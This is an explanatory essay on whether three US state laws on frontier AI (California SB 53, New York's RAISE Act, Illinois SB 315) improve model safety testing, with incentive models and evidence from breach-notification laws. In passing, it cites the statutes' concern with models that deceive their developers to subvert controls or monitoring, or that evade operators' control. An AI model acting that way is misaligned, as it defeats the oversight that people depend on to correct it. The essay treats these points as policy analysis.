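# Do differing state mandates for AI model testing improve safety practice?

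## What the state laws ask AI developers to do

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Under all three laws, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must publish a document on how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, publish a report whenever they release a new model, and tell the state when something goes seriously wrong. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, although two of the main duties in Illinois start a year later.

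None of the three statutes names a test that a developer must run. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law "explicitly mandates that specific tests be performed". A developer has to state whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk, and then do what it stated. It is hard to tell whether several such laws make developers test their models better, because each can change what a developer tests, what it writes about its tests, or both.

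Safety practice covers which tests a developer runs, how thoroughly it runs them, who checks them, and whether the results change a decision. Documentation is what the developer writes about that practice for regulators or the public. Documentation can grow while practice stays the same, as when a company that has run good tests for years starts publishing them because a law requires it. Another company may publish a long and careful account of limited testing. Documentation can also change practice, for example when a lawyer checking a company's published promises discovers that nobody ran one of the tests, and the engineers then run it. These cases look much alike from outside because each produces a longer document.

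The California and New York legislatures both recorded in their laws' opening findings that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. A good framework from 2026 may therefore have little to do with any statute. With only California's law in force that year, nobody has yet observed how developers behave under several of these laws at once.

### What a model evaluation is

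A frontier model evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something that bears on a serious risk. For biological weapons, the developer wants to know whether the model gives a would-be attacker real help beyond what a search engine and a textbook provide. The cheaper method is an exam, in which testers ask the model questions about laboratory work and compare its score with experts' scores. The more expensive method is a controlled trial. Testers recruit people without specialist training, give half of them the model and the internet and the other half only the internet, and set both groups harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a pathogen. If the group with the model does much better, the difference is the model's contribution, which people in the field call "uplift".

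Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score could mean that the model lacks a capability or only that it declined to answer. If it declined, someone who later finds a way around the refusals would get the full capability. Careful testers therefore use a version of the model without the refusal training, give it tools and many attempts, and keep improving their prompts until the score stops rising.

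Better testing, then, could mean any of the following:

- The tests cover more of the risks. A developer with excellent biology tests may have nothing on cyberattacks, or on models that escape their operators' control.
- The testers try harder to draw the capability out. This is expensive, and it is the easiest thing to cut when a release date is close.
- Somebody outside the company checks the work, with enough access and time to find what the company missed.
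- The results can change a decision. If a trial shows dangerous uplift, the developer delays the release, adds safeguards or keeps the model in-house. A rigorous test that nobody would act on does little for safety.

A published report can show the first of these fairly well and can at least name the outside testers. It shows much less about how hard the testers tried or what the company would have done if the results had been worse.

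### What a developer must write, and then do

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, set the pattern. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the statutory text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

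The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that the public can already get elsewhere in a substantially similar form does not count. The uplift trial likewise subtracts what the internet already provides.

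At the centre of the law stands the frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, and it must describe how the developer approaches ten topics. Half of these bear directly on testing:

- the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them
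- the safeguards it applies in light of those assessments
- how it reviews assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it handles catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The remaining topics are technical standards and best practices, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, and internal governance.

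The statute requires developers to describe their approach to each of the ten topics. It sets no threshold, no method of assessment and no minimum amount of outside testing. Under a literal reading, a framework stating that the company rarely uses outside testers would meet the requirement to describe its approach to outside testing. An attorney general might argue that the legislature expected more, but the wording gives that argument little support.

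A large developer must comply with its own framework, and if it doesn't, it faces the same civil penalty as one that publishes no framework. If a company commits in its framework to an uplift trial before every release, it is legally required to run those trials. A competitor that commits to "appropriate evaluations" has a less definite obligation. A company must review its framework at least once a year, and it may make material changes, including to its testing commitments, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

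The second document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, if any did. The developer conducts these assessments under its own framework, so the report's content again depends on what the developer chose to promise. Companies may put this information in a system card, the technical document that many already published with each model.

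Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Under this rule, a company cannot tell the public that it ran a test it skipped, even if it never promised the test and so may have been free to skip it.

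Then there are critical safety incidents, which a developer must report to the state. The statute recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

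The fourth kind of incident does not require an injury, but it excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke. An alarming test result is therefore not in itself an incident. A developer that finds dangerous biological uplift in a trial does not have to file an incident report with the state, though the finding should appear in the transparency report if the company releases the model.

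None of the three laws lets an official stop a release because of a test result. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the same design more favourably. In its account, the state trusts companies, which hold much of the relevant technical expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to verify what the companies claim. The statute clearly places that trust in companies but provides less for verification. California requires no audit, and its Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports but has no duty to check whether companies follow their frameworks.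 Singer and colleagues also conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

### How the three laws differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Both laws repeat much of SB 53 word for word, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and of a critical safety incident (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

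| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; only models with some link to New York; academic research exempt | Same thresholds |
| Framework | Ten topics; yearly review | Same ten topics, "in detail"; yearly review | Same ten topics; yearly review |
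| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
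| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

Lawyers describe the three state laws in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as one regulatory template, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions fit, because a developer can probably write one framework and one system card that satisfy all three states but has to deal separately with three regulators. Each law lets a developer meet some or all of its duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state designates one, but none accepts compliance with another state's law in the same way.

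Most of the differences have little to do with testing. A 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident requires a faster internal procedure than a 15-day one, and in New York and Illinois it can start running as soon as the developer reasonably believes an incident occurred. But neither deadline requires an extra evaluation. New York and Illinois also impose administrative duties that are the same whether or not a company tests its models. Large developers must register, name their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

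A few differences might have more effect. New York's codified law, *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each topic, while California's requires one that describes how the developer "approaches" it. Gluck thinks the different verb may mean nothing, or may suggest slightly more attention to what the company actually does. The phrase "in detail" looks more useful, because a detailed promise is easier to check and enforce than a general one. New York also authorises its new office to write rules and add reporting or publication requirements, so the office could require more information about testing without new legislation. But this power does not obviously extend to which tests developers run.

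Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, the only duty in the three laws that has an outsider check compliance from inside the company. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the statute's framework and reporting section, which largely means whether it kept commitments it wrote for itself.

Employees may matter as much as auditors because they are the most likely to know that a test did not happen. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law. A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. The Illinois bill contains almost the same protection, but New York's law has none.

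Law firms have given different dates for when the Illinois duties begin. MS Law Group (2026), writing before the governor signed the bill, expected most operational requirements by 2028, whereas Wilson Sonsini (2026) dates most provisions to January 1, 2027. The statute supports Wilson Sonsini's reading. The framework and the audit are the only substantive requirements that start in 2028, so registration, transparency reports and incident reports start in 2027. For the first year, transparency reports must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap probably makes little practical difference, since the same companies already need a framework for California.

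The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. In all three states, the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can bring a case. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered, although a company that breaches several duties could face several penalties. A finding that a developer ignored its own safety framework would also bring bad publicity, which may well deter most of these companies more than the penalties do.

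New York has started building a staff to pursue such cases. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, and the Department of Financial Services has opened registration ahead of the January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that the state is also setting up a research centre to examine whether AI systems are safe and secure. If the centre gets adequate access to frontier models, it could do testing that the RAISE Act does not require.

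### The older parallel: breach notification laws

There is little direct evidence, and the longest comparable record comes from breach notification laws, which require an organisation to tell people when it has exposed their personal data. California's took effect in 2003, and the other states followed one by one until 2018. Legislators meant these laws to help people protect themselves, for example by cancelling a stolen card and watching for fraud. They also meant to give companies a reason to spend on security beforehand, since a company would have to announce its failures and face bad press. This second aim is relevant to AI because a pure notification duty prescribes no security measure, much as the AI laws prescribe no test, yet it might still improve security by making failure embarrassing. Both sets of laws also spread as similar but not identical state rules for companies that operate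 nationally.

The comparison is weak in several places. Nobody can protect themselves against a pandemic by reading a transparency report, so the first way has no real counterpart. A breach also has a date and victims, and stolen data may turn up for sale whether or not the company admits anything. Skipping a test doesn't change how the model works, so customers notice nothing, and there is nothing for anyone to discover unless an employee speaks up or something terrible happens.

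AI incident reports are also less public than breach notices. A breach notice goes to the people whose data the company exposed, and often reaches the press soon afterwards. An AI incident report goes to a state office, and all three states exempt these reports from their public records laws. The states must publish or send legislators an annual summary with anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Any embarrassment the AI laws create must therefore come mainly from frameworks and transparency reports, which the developers write themselves.

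Breach laws cover millions of organisations, and because states adopted them in different years, researchers could compare places that had a law with places that did not. The AI laws cover a handful of companies, most of which will soon be subject to all three at once, so researchers will have no similar group of developers outside the laws for comparison. The small number does make enforcement easier. A few competent people can read every frontier AI framework and ask each company whether it ran the tests it promised, whereas no regulator could have inspected the security of every business that held a customer list.

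## How several mandates could raise or lower safety testing

Three states will soon regulate the same few developers, and older theories of regulation give conflicting predictions of how they will respond. A company might follow the most demanding law everywhere, move effort from testing to whatever the states inspect, or write policies that satisfy all three states and change little else. The same company could do all three at once.

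### One procedure for every state

The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in the 1990s, based on the state's strict consumer and environmental rules. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, explain that when a large, rich market adopts a strict rule, companies elsewhere must meet it to sell there. Once they have paid to redesign the product, they lose economies of scale if they also make a laxer version for their home market. They then want their own government to adopt the strict rule too, partly because it would hurt domestic competitors who haven't adapted. Companies and environmental groups can therefore lobby on the same side.

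Car emissions standards fit this account fairly well. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* reports large-sample evidence consistent with the idea that developing countries tighten their standards when they export cars and parts to countries with stricter ones.

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, distinguishes between companies applying a strict rule everywhere and governments later writing it into law. The first often happens without the second. Whether companies do the first depends mostly on whether they can vary their conduct by market. A merger is the clearest case where they can't. When the European Union blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval became irrelevant because the companies could not merge in only some markets. By contrast, an employer can easily pay different minimum wages in different countries.

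Testing before release looks much more like the merger. A developer trains one model and releases it nationwide, so testing it more thoroughly for New Yorkers than for Californians would make little sense. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) therefore expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data protection regulation. Registrations, fees and incident reports are easier to handle state by state.

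Vogel and Kagan conclude that the California effect works better for rules about products than for rules about how companies make them. Emissions rules change the car itself, for example, whereas steel from a dirty furnace is the same as any other steel. Within the EU, rules on production methods were often lowest-common-denominator bargains that wrote existing practice into law. Safety testing is a production method in this sense, since customers cannot see it in the model, so the California effect may be weaker for it. However, Greenhill and co-authors found that labour rights in exporting countries tended to follow those in the countries that bought their goods, even though labour rights don't show in the product either. The state AI laws also apply directly to the developer, so they don't depend on what a buyer can see.

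A more serious obstacle is another of Vogel and Kagan's conditions for the effect, that the leading market's standard be significantly stricter. None of the three states sets a minimum amount of testing. A developer that followed the strictest element of each law would have to report incidents within 72 hours, write its framework "in detail" and undergo a yearly audit. Bradford points out that companies can end up this way with stricter combined requirements than any single regulator asked for. But only the detail and the audit bear on testing, and both do so indirectly.

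### What states copy from one another

States also copy one another's laws. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised that states could pioneer new policies while working to harmonise them to limit the burden on developers. Illinois did roughly that when it adopted much of the earlier laws and added the audit requirement.

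Such additions can spread to other states. Vogel and Kagan describe a "demonstration effect", an idea they take from the legal scholar Peter Swire, in which companies that have met a strict rule in one place can no longer easily argue that it is impossible or ruinous elsewhere. If the Illinois audits prove workable in 2028, California and New York will have a working example to copy.

Weak rules can spread by the same route. A legislator who wants to pass a bill quickly has good reason to copy text that has already survived industry lobbying in another state, and that text may be mild. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis, and the other two states start from the same lower figure. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) suggests that large developers can tolerate such laws because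 disclosure takes money and executives' attention but doesn't threaten their business the way a ban on releasing models that fail a test would.

This drift differs from a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules to attract business, as Delaware did with company law. That kind of race happens when companies can avoid a state's rules by moving away. An AI developer that moves its headquarters to Texas will still want customers in New York, so New York's law will still apply to it. The risk with drift is that each state settles for the rules the previous state got. The similarity of the three laws can't show whether this has happened, because the laws would also be similar if states had copied a strong rule.

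### Effort follows inspection

Even a well-drafted disclosure law could draw effort away from testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test.

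In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees noisy signals of the results and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal. The worker's payoff is expected pay minus the personal burden of the effort and an allowance for risk that grows with the variance of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on the case where the burden depends only on total effort, so more effort on one task makes it harder to put effort into any other. Raising the rate for a measured task then draws effort away from the rest. They show that the harder the competing tasks are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one, and that a flat wage can be the best contract.

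A developer under a disclosure law is in a similar position. Regulators can read its documents but can hardly see how hard its testers tried. The developer will add hours to each activity until

*value of the last hour of testing = value of the last hour of documentation = cost of one more hour of work*

A disclosure law makes documentation more valuable, so the developer does more of it. If this raises the cost of each additional hour of work, the developer will cut the testing that is no longer worth that cost. If the developer can hire more people at the same cost, testing stays where it was. The effect on testing therefore depends on whether testers' time is scarce. Companies of this size can probably afford more staff, but few people can design a good uplift trial, and the weeks before a release are limited.

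The loss may be smaller for two reasons. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer does best to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A developer that gives the reports to a compliance team protects its testers' time in this way, although the testers must still supply the facts. Reporting and testing may also help each other, since writing up a test can expose a gap that leads to more testing. The basic model leaves this out because tasks in it only compete for time.

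### Policies that come to count as compliance

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker responds to a fixed standard, but the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how the standard itself can change. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how American employers responded when Congress passed civil rights laws that banned discrimination without spelling out what an employer had to do. Employers created visible structures such as anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from company to company as good practice. Courts then began to accept the existence of a policy as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether it worked. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues call this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help determine what the law requires.

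Edelman's account applies best where the rule is vague, outcomes are hard to measure, and professionals stand between the law and the people who carry it out. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence about the quality of anyone's testing. SB 53 also gives industry practice a formal role by requiring a framework to cover how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the large developers all settled on a written exam as their test for biological risk, an attorney general would find it hard to argue that one of them should have run a controlled trial.

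Having several state regulators could strengthen or weaken safety testing. If one regulator accepts a framework as adequate, the others have a reason to accept it too. But developers need all three offices to accept it, and one sceptical office could break that consensus by asking for the underlying results. Edelman's evidence also comes from a very large number of employers and from judges who hear every kind of case. A specialised office that deals with a handful of companies should be harder to satisfy with a well-written policy, unless it depends on those companies for its technical knowledge.

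### A simple model of testing and paperwork

Testing and paperwork respond differently to an extra law. Suppose that a single number could express how much testing a developer does. Then

*testing = the highest of the company's voluntary level and each state's legal minimum*

If the company would choose a testing level of 60 anyway, a state law requiring 50 changes nothing. A second law requiring 55 also changes nothing, but one requiring 70 raises the level by 10. In this model, only the highest minimum matters, however many laws there are. The three states enforce only what the developer promised, so if the developer gives all three the same framework, the second and third laws add no new minimum.

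This account is incomplete. The rule applies separately to each dimension of testing, such as the range of risks and the amount of outside checking, so laws that are strict on different points could together require more than any one of them does. The amount of voluntary testing can also change. A company may test more after it reads a competitor's framework, or less because its testers are busy with reports.

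Paperwork does grow with the number of laws:

*paperwork = cost of the first law + the part of each further law's cost that the company cannot cover by reusing earlier work*

A hypothetical developer has 10,000 staff hours a year for testing and reporting combined. Complying with the first law takes 600 hours, and two more laws requiring the same amount of work follow.

| Invented example | One law | Three laws, 80% reuse | Three laws, 20% reuse |
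|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of paperwork | 600 | 840 | 1,560 |
| Hours left for testing | 9,400 | 9,160 | 8,440 |
| Hours taken by the two extra laws | – | 240 | 960 |
| Their share of all hours | – | 2.4% | 9.6% |

With 80% reuse, each extra law takes 120 hours, and a company could make up the lost testing time with one part-time hire. With 20% reuse, each takes 480 hours, and testing loses about a tenth of its time unless the company expands the budget.

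Davis Wright Tremaine sees a single template in the three laws, which implies the high rate of reuse. Levi and colleagues describe a patchwork, which implies a lower rate. The high rate looks more accurate for the framework and the transparency report, but a developer can reuse little earlier work for the Illinois audit. The audit is still more than paperwork, because an auditor may discover that a developer never ran a test it had promised.

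If ten more states passed laws of the same size, complying with them would take 1,200 hours at 80% reuse and 4,800 hours at 20%, nearly half of the developer's total. With that many laws, fairly small differences between them could add many hours of work.

### The incentive to promise less

Most safety laws punish a company for falling short of a standard that the government wrote, but California's SB 53 has each developer write its own. Penalizing developers for breaking their commitments gives them a reason to keep those commitments, but also a reason to make fewer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that nothing in the law stops a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk.

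Consider a developer deciding whether to commit to an outside trial before each release. Its choice depends on four amounts:

- the value of the promise, *V*, from customers, staff, investors and officials who trust the company more because of it
- the cost of running the trial, *C*, including any delay
- the chance, *q*, that somebody discovers a broken promise
- the damage if they do, which is the fine *F* plus the loss of reputation *L*

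If the developer promises the trial and runs it, it gains *V − C*. If it promises the trial but skips it, it can expect to gain *V − q(F + L)*. If it neither promises nor runs the trial, its payoff is zero.

When enforcement is weak, a developer has an incentive to promise a trial it won't run, because it gains the promise's value, *V*, at little risk. If the fine or the chance of discovery rises enough, breaking the promise is no longer worthwhile. The developer then runs the trial if *V* is greater than the trial's cost, *C*, and removes the promise from its framework if *V* is smaller.

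Extra states could matter here even though they add no minimum. Suppose, as an invented example, that the trial costs $3 million, each state's fine is $1 million, and exposure would do $20 million of damage to the company's reputation. If one state has a 10% chance of discovering a broken promise, the expected cost of breaking it is $2.1 million. If three states each have an independent 10% chance, and all three fine the company once any of them discovers it, the chance of discovery rises to about 27% and the expected cost to about $6.2 million.

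| Invented example | Promise worth $4 million | Promise worth $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| One state enforces | Promises the trial and skips it | Promises the trial and skips it |
| Three states enforce | Promises the trial and runs it | Promises nothing and runs no trial |

The extra laws produce a real trial in one case but only a more honest framework in the other. The figures somewhat overstate the effect of the extra laws, because three attorneys general would probably rely on the same whistleblower or news story, so the chance of discovery would rise by less than the figures assume.

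The size of the fine matters little in this example. Tripling it with one state enforcing would raise the expected cost of a broken promise by $0.2 million, while doubling the chance of discovery would add $2.1 million. But California has few ways to discover a breach, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects it to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, so investigators would have something to find. From 2028, the Illinois auditors should raise the chance of discovery further.

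None of the effects described so far makes a developer test less than it would have without the laws. That can happen to a company that tests well but sometimes slips, for instance by running its trial on a slightly earlier version of the model. SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not breaches of the framework, although the penalty depends on the violation's severity, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. If the company slips in one release out of ten, a precise promise has an expected cost of $0.21 million with one state and $0.62 million with three. If the precise wording is worth $0.5 million to the company, it will keep that wording under one law and switch to "appropriate evaluations" under three. It may well keep running the same trial, but if a release is late and somebody proposes skipping the trial, the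 company no longer has a legal duty to run it.

A developer can also weaken its commitments openly, since the law lets it change its framework if it explains why. A company that expects to break a promise can avoid the penalty by withdrawing the promise first. It then risks only bad publicity, and that risk is small if nobody reads the new version closely. Developers were already revising their voluntary frameworks before any law required an explanation.

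This depends heavily on *V*. Disclosure laws are based on the belief that investors, customers and the public will reward companies with strong commitments and punish those with weak ones. That seems plausible for a large customer that compares frameworks before signing a contract, but much less so for somebody choosing a chatbot. A developer with excellent tests would gain from a law that forced its competitors to match them, so it would have reason to join campaigners in supporting one, like the businesses in Vogel's account. The current laws offer it little of this advantage because each competitor writes its own standard.

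### What one would observe

A company that makes its framework vaguer may be testing as before and only protecting itself from liability. Changes in specific tests, staff and release decisions are stronger evidence of a change in practice, especially if they follow the laws' effective dates and are largest at companies whose earlier frameworks were weak. Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but would need company records or interviews to learn how testers spend their time.

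| Evidence | If the mandates raised testing | If they left it unchanged | If they lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments in frameworks | Name more tests, with clear triggers for running them | Describe the same tests at greater length | Replace named tests with general wording, and the tests then stop |
| Tests in transparency reports | Cover new risks and try harder to draw out capabilities | Match those in system cards from before the laws | Disappear, or become cheaper and shorter |
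| Outside evaluators | Get more time and deeper access | Do the same work but appear more prominently | Get less time, or give way to auditors who check only compliance |
| Staff time | More hours go to testing | Only legal and compliance hours grow | Testers spend more of their hours on reports and fewer on tests |
| Release decisions | More delays or added safeguards after bad results | No change in how often results alter a release | Developers loosen thresholds or release despite bad results |
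| When a further state's law takes effect | Companies add tests or fix gaps that the new regulator or auditor finds | Companies add filings and nothing else | Companies cut promises or testing hours again |

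## What natural experiments show about breach notification laws

Most studies of breach notification laws measure harm, such as identity theft or the number of breaches. Only a few measure what companies did to protect their data, which is more comparable to safety practice.

### How the comparison works

Economists treat the spread of breach notification laws as a natural experiment. California's law took effect in 2003, and by the end of 2009 another 44 states had one, so for the years between, economists can compare states that had a law with states that didn't. This comes fairly close to an ideal test, which would impose a law on a random half of the states and compare the two halves.

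Researchers mostly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change over the same period in places without one. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) illustrates the method with reports of identity theft per 100,000 people in Colorado, which had adopted a law, and New Mexico, which had not.

| | Colorado | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|
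| 2006 | 92.5 | 83.0 |
| 2007 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| Change | −3.5 | +4.5 |

If Colorado's reports would also have risen by 4.5 without the law, the law prevented 8 reports per 100,000 people. Looking at Colorado alone would give an estimate of only 3.5. Comparing the two states in 2007 alone would suggest that the law increased identity theft, because Colorado still had more of it than the other state.

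The weak point is the assumption that Colorado would have followed New Mexico. Suppose that one gang in Albuquerque caused New Mexico's whole increase. Colorado's reports would then have stayed level without the law, and the law's effect would be 3.5 rather than 8. Researchers reduce this risk by using every state over many years, usually with an equation like this:

*outcome = the state's usual level + the national level that year + the effect of the law, if the state has one + chance*

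State fixed effects account for lasting differences between states, such as California's size, and year fixed effects account for anything that affects the whole country in a given year. Researchers also check whether states with and without a law followed similar trends before adoption.

If states had adopted these laws when identity theft was unusually high, it might have fallen afterwards even without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti) found no sign that states with more identity theft passed their laws earlier or faster. Chance played a large part in the passage of California's law. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) recounts that hackers broke into a state data centre holding legislators' own details while the bill was pending. The centre's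 managers did not disclose the breach for two months. Once the news came out, the bill passed quickly with no votes against it.

### Identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They estimate that adopting a law cut reported identity theft by 5.7%, with an error range of about 2% to 10%. In the version published in 2011, the estimate is 6.1%. When they measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the fall was smaller and less certain, at about 4%.

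The study can't show how much of this fall came from customers protecting themselves and how much from better security. Romanosky and colleagues found the clearest effect about a year after adoption. They suggest that people may have paid attention to the notices for a while and then started to ignore them. Better security would more likely have produced an effect that grew over time.

The size of the fall is also a little surprising, because most identity theft doesn't begin with a company's breach. In a study of Secret Service cases that Romanosky and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the thefts with a known source began at a company. If that share is typical, a 5.7% fall in all identity theft means the laws prevented about a fifth of the thefts that breaches cause. That seems a large effect for notification letters, especially as 44% of victims in an FTC survey had ignored theirs.

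Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, repeated the analysis for 2005 to 2010 and found a similar fall of about 5%. When they extended it to 2019, the estimate shrank to about 3% and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They conclude that the laws did little to reduce the misuse of data in the long run.

Their figures allow a less pessimistic reading. The margin of error for the longer period runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 2%, so it still includes the earlier study's 5.7% fall. Their year-by-year estimates of the effect on the number of thefts grow from a fall of about 9% in the first year after adoption to about 30% in the tenth, although the tenth-year figure is far too uncertain to rely on. The effect may have faded, or it may have become too hard to measure once few states without a law remained.

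Kesari uses FTC reports going back to 2000 and a different method, synthetic control, which compares each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of states without one. The weights make the mix match the adopting state's trend in identity theft reports before adoption, and any gap that opens afterwards counts as the law's effect. Kesari estimates that a basic notification law reduced identity theft reports by roughly 3–5%.

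The three studies therefore roughly agree on a fall of a few percent, at least in the early years. But they all rely on the same FTC complaints, so they share the flaws in that data. A new law may make people more aware of identity theft and more likely to report it, which would hide part of a real fall. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting mentions of identity theft in each state's newspapers, and their result held up.

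### The number of breaches

A fall in breaches would be better evidence of improved security than a fall in identity theft, since customers can't prevent a breach by cancelling their cards. Vaaler and Greenwood took their breach records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit whose database listed more than 9,000 breaches by January 2022. They compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant change in the number of breaches or records exposed after notification laws took effect. They got the same result for hacking and employee mistakes, for health care and other sectors, and for the early years of the laws.

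They call these results precisely estimated nulls, meaning that the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. I don't think their numbers support that. Their central estimate is 4% fewer breaches, with a margin of error from 24% fewer to 21% more, so a law that prevented one breach in ten would be well within that range. For records exposed, they count an effect as meaningful only if it exceeds 36% of a standard deviation, which in their data means a fall of more than 80%. They acknowledge that they would need a sample several times larger to estimate the number of breaches with more confidence.

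Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, find the opposite, with significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. They also use difference-in-differences, but follow individual companies instead of state totals. The fall was larger at companies that relied more on sensitive customer data, operated where privacy protection was stricter, or held more digital and other intangible assets. This pattern makes sense if the laws worked by making companies fear exposure, because many of those companies had more to lose.

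Kim and colleagues also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint information technology executives and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls. Fixing a known weakness is closer to a change in practice than appointing an executive, which is a visible step that could substitute for real change in the way Edelman describes in her account of civil rights law.

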